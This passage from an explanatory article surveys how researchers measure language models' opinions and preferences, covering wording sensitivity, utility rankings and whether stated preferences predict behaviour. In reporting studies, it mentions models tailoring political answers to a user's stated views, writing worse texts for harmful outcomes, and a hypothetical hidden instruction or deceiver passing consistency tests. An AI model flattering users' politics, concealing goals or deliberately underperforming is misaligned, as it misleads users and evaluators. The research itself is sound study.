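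purpose sensitivity = Var(E[v | intent]) / Var(v)

articulation sensitivity = E[Var(E[v | prompt] | intent)] / Var(v)

model uncertainty = E[Var(v | prompt)] / Var(v)

Here E is an average and Var is a variance. Purpose sensitivity is the share of variation in the answers due to changes in what the user asks, and articulation sensitivity is the share due to wording. Model uncertainty is the remaining share, which comes from different answers to the same prompt. A good model should have high purpose sensitivity and low articulation sensitivity.

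The table applies the formulas to four imaginary models. Each rates "Euthanasia is morally acceptable" and its opposite in two wordings, with "agree" counted as 1 and "disagree" as 0.

| Agrees with the statement (two wordings) | Agrees with its opposite (two wordings) | Purpose | Articulation | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 90%, 90% | 90%, 90% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
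| 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 90%, 70% | 30%, 10% | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.60 |

The model in the second row agrees with nearly everything, so its answers depend on neither the wording nor the meaning. The last model is less predictable and slightly sensitive to wording, but its answers contain information about which view it favours.

Kunievsky and Evans asked models how many trucks to rent for a given number of moving boxes. They tested three numbers of boxes and 50 wordings, and collected 50 answers to each prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, wording explained only about 0.4% of the variance in answers, but the number of trucks it recommended barely rose with the number of boxes. A 70-billion-parameter model adjusted its answer to the number of boxes but was more sensitive to wording. A score based only on paraphrases would have favoured the smaller model.

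For opinions, it is hard to choose a change of meaning that ought to change the answer. Reversing a statement usually works, but switching from whether euthanasia is acceptable to whether it should be legal doesn't work. Passing the test also doesn't show where the answers come from. A model with a hidden instruction to defend euthanasia would agree that it is acceptable, reject the opposite statement and get a perfect score.

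### The case that the questionnaire creates the opinion

Some researchers conclude from results like these that a questionnaire produces an opinion rather than measuring one the model already has. Röttger and colleagues made this argument in 2024, comparing models' results on the Political Compass Test to a spinning arrow. If an opinion belonged to the model, two reasonable ways of asking about it should give similar results. High consistency within one questionnaire doesn't refute this argument, because all the prompts share the questionnaire's format, which is itself a cue.

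Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from international surveys. They reversed the direction of the answer scale, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey data. A researcher could therefore mistake an effect of the question format for a cultural difference.

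In their best-known experiment, Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of saving lives in pairs of countries drawn from a set of 11. The model ranked some countries above others when a four-point scale forced it to favour one side, but when a five-point scale included a "no preference" option, it chose that option every time.

Forced choice can make a model appear to have preferences it would not otherwise express, but this doesn't settle which format is right. Companies train models to treat people equally, so "no preference" could be a trained response. A weak but real preference would also disappear on the longer scale, just as a person who very slightly prefers tea to coffee may say they don't mind. To tell these apart, a researcher has to look at how the model behaves when nobody asks for its preference.

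Barmettler's comparison of two political instruments comes closer to this. On a Swiss voter questionnaire, models agreed most with left-wing parties, but on the referendum proposals, five of eight agreed most with a centrist party. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict the direction of its votes (rank correlation of −0.25, p = 0.55).

The general shift towards the centre is better supported than the finding that the questionnaire failed to predict the models' other answers. With only eight models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.5. The models' positions on the questionnaire were also very similar, so there were few differences to base a prediction on. The shift may partly reflect the topics, since the two instruments covered different proposals. Barmettler's preferred explanation is that models accept progressive principles but reject many specific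 changes.

Rewriting a questionnaire to suit language models doesn't seem to make their answers more consistent. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) gave models personality tests with the questions in 250 different orders. They also rewrote human-centred items, for example changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects". The answers varied about as much as before. Even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. A standard deviation of 0.3 can reflect a fairly small change, such as an answer that moves by one point in one order out of ten. Earlier questions and answers stayed in the conversation, so each new order gave the model a different context.

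### The case that models have coherent preferences

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues took the opposite view. They had models choose between many pairs of outcomes and assigned each outcome a number, its utility, so that the larger the difference in utility between two outcomes, the more often the model chose the higher one. According to *AI Revealed Preferences*, they found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. Khan and colleagues ran their experiment on the value of lives in response to this work.

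The main evidence that a model has a coherent ranking is that the ranking predicts choices the researchers did not use to calculate it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome, such as policies or lives saved in different countries. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and kind of outcome, which would not be possible if the answers were random.

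Defenders of coherent preferences can also point out that people's survey answers depend on the format, yet we still say that people have preferences. Differences between models may be much larger than the effects of phrasing. Barmettler cites a finding by Sakhawat and colleagues (2026) that the choice of model explained over 90% of the variance in political positions and phrasing less than 2%. If so, researchers can reliably compare two models even when they can't reliably measure either model's exact position.

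Predicting held-out choices shows only that a model follows some rule for ordering the options. A model that always chose the country that comes first alphabetically would have a perfectly coherent ranking, and utilities fitted to its choices would predict new ones almost perfectly. A single ranking may also be too simple. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* varied the order, wording and labels of its forced choices and still found that several rankings per model predicted choices better than one.

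*AI Revealed Preferences* provides stronger evidence because its 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, the models chose between a short and a long version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. When tedious and creative tasks required the same output length, models usually chose the short version more often for the tedious ones. A general habit of choosing less work can't explain this difference, because it would affect both kinds of task. The study also randomised the position of the options and corrected for position bias.

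### Do stated preferences predict behaviour?

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They asked each model for an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its text won a competition. The outcome was near the top of the model's ranking in one version and near the bottom in the other. Three other models judged which text was better without knowing the outcomes.

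| Comparison | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to do its best against not urged | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" against told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The interval for the 51.2% result runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average effect is small. The other rows rule out some simple explanations for such a small effect. The models could write better texts when urged to, and the judges could recognise them. The models also did not ignore the promised outcomes entirely, since their work got worse when the outcomes were harmful. The result for grant abstracts alone was 53.8%, with an interval up to 58.3%, so a modest effect on that task is possible.

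Preferences may predict other kinds of behaviour better. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. *Value Leakage* (2026), by contrast, reports that when a task earned a donation, how long models persisted depended on the recipient. A preference can show up in a model's advice or persistence without affecting the quality of its essays.

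The most precise studies of the link between what models say and what they do use probabilities. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) described patients to four model configurations and asked each for the probability of an illness. In a separate conversation, each had to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. This setup tests whether the stated probability guides the decision.

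A model's decision should contain no information about whether the patient is ill beyond what its stated probability already gives. Suppose a model states a probability of 60% for many patients but tends to diagnose only those who are ill. Its decisions must then rely on something that the stated probability leaves out. All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed this test to some degree. Adding the decision to the probability reduced the error in predicting illness by about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

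A model's decisions should also move in one direction as its stated probability rises. Only one of the 16 combinations clearly violated this condition. The stated probabilities were therefore imperfect but useful guides to the models' decisions, especially for the stronger models. Yamin and colleagues note that passing both tests would not prove that a model holds the belief it reports, because a sophisticated enough deceiver could also pass.

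The test for extra information requires knowing who was really ill, so it can't be adapted to the euthanasia item, but the other test can. A researcher could ask a model to rate its support for many policies from 0 to 100, then have it vote on them in separate conversations. If the ratings predict its votes, the model should vote "yes" more often on policies it rated higher.

### From one question to related questions

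A model's stable answer to one question may be a poor guide to its answers to related questions. When Kour and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B each question five times, its reliability was 0.99 out of 1. Its topical consistency, which is one minus the standard deviation of its average answers to different questions on the same topic, was only 0.36. The model gave nearly the same answer each time a question was repeated, but its answers to related questions often fell on opposite sides.

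Models with stronger opinions tended to have lower topical consistency, with a correlation of about −0.9. This is partly arithmetic, because a model that answers "neutral" to everything has a topical consistency of 1, and only answers far from neutral can differ greatly from each other. It can also be reasonable to answer related questions differently.

Ceron and colleagues say a model has a political bias if it has reliable preferences on particular policies, and a political worldview if those preferences also fit together. They considered only statements on which a model kept the same position across repeated samples and when they paraphrased the statement, reversed it or reordered the answer options. The larger models supported environmental protection and the welfare state, as left-wing parties do, but also stricter law and order. They took no clear side on migration.

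Ceron and colleagues conclude that these models have biases but no consistent worldview. They judge consistency by how parties combine policies, though plenty of voters favour both generous welfare and tough policing. Still, the result means that a researcher who knows one of these models reliably supports a larger welfare state could not predict its position on migration from that.

### When the model knows who is asking

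Most consistency tests use prompts from an anonymous user with no stated views. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts that reveal more. Ten models answered questions on ten political topics, each worded in the terms of opposing sides, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. Such terms can imply different facts, so these reversals don't measure the effect of wording alone.

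The researchers also kept the survey question the same and added a short description of the user. When users called themselves liberal or conservative, the models' answers moved towards those users' views. On a five-point scale, answers to the two groups differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The user's race, gender, age and education had much smaller effects. Claude Haiku 5.5 almost always kept the same side when the vocabulary was loaded, but it still adjusted its answers to the user's politics.

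These shifts can occur even when a model's answers are highly consistent from run to run. A model could give every liberal user one answer and every conservative user another, without contradicting itself within either group. Its lasting disposition would be to adapt to the user rather than to favour one side. A thousand runs with an anonymous user would show only how the model answers when it has no information about the user's views.

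### What a stable answer lets us predict

If a model answered "yes" to the euthanasia item under many wordings, a researcher can predict that the same version will probably answer "yes" to an anonymous user who asks in a similar way with the same answer options. If the answer also reversed when the statement was reversed, and the model still took the same side when "no preference" was an option, the researcher can rule out some habits, such as always agreeing, and extend the prediction to other questionnaires with similar formats.

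Predictions about free conversation are less certain. For the seven open-weight models in the study by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, multiple-choice and open-text answers fell on the same side of the political scale in 70.6% of matched cases. Predicting the side of the open-text answers from the multiple-choice answers would therefore have been wrong about three times in ten.

Predicting how a model would advise a patient's family, or how an AI agent in a hospital would handle a request to die, requires evidence from those settings. To get it, a researcher can use the questionnaire to predict what the model will do in realistic held-out cases, with users who have different views, and then check the predictions. If the predictions are no better than those made without the questionnaire, its results describe only how the model fills in questionnaires.
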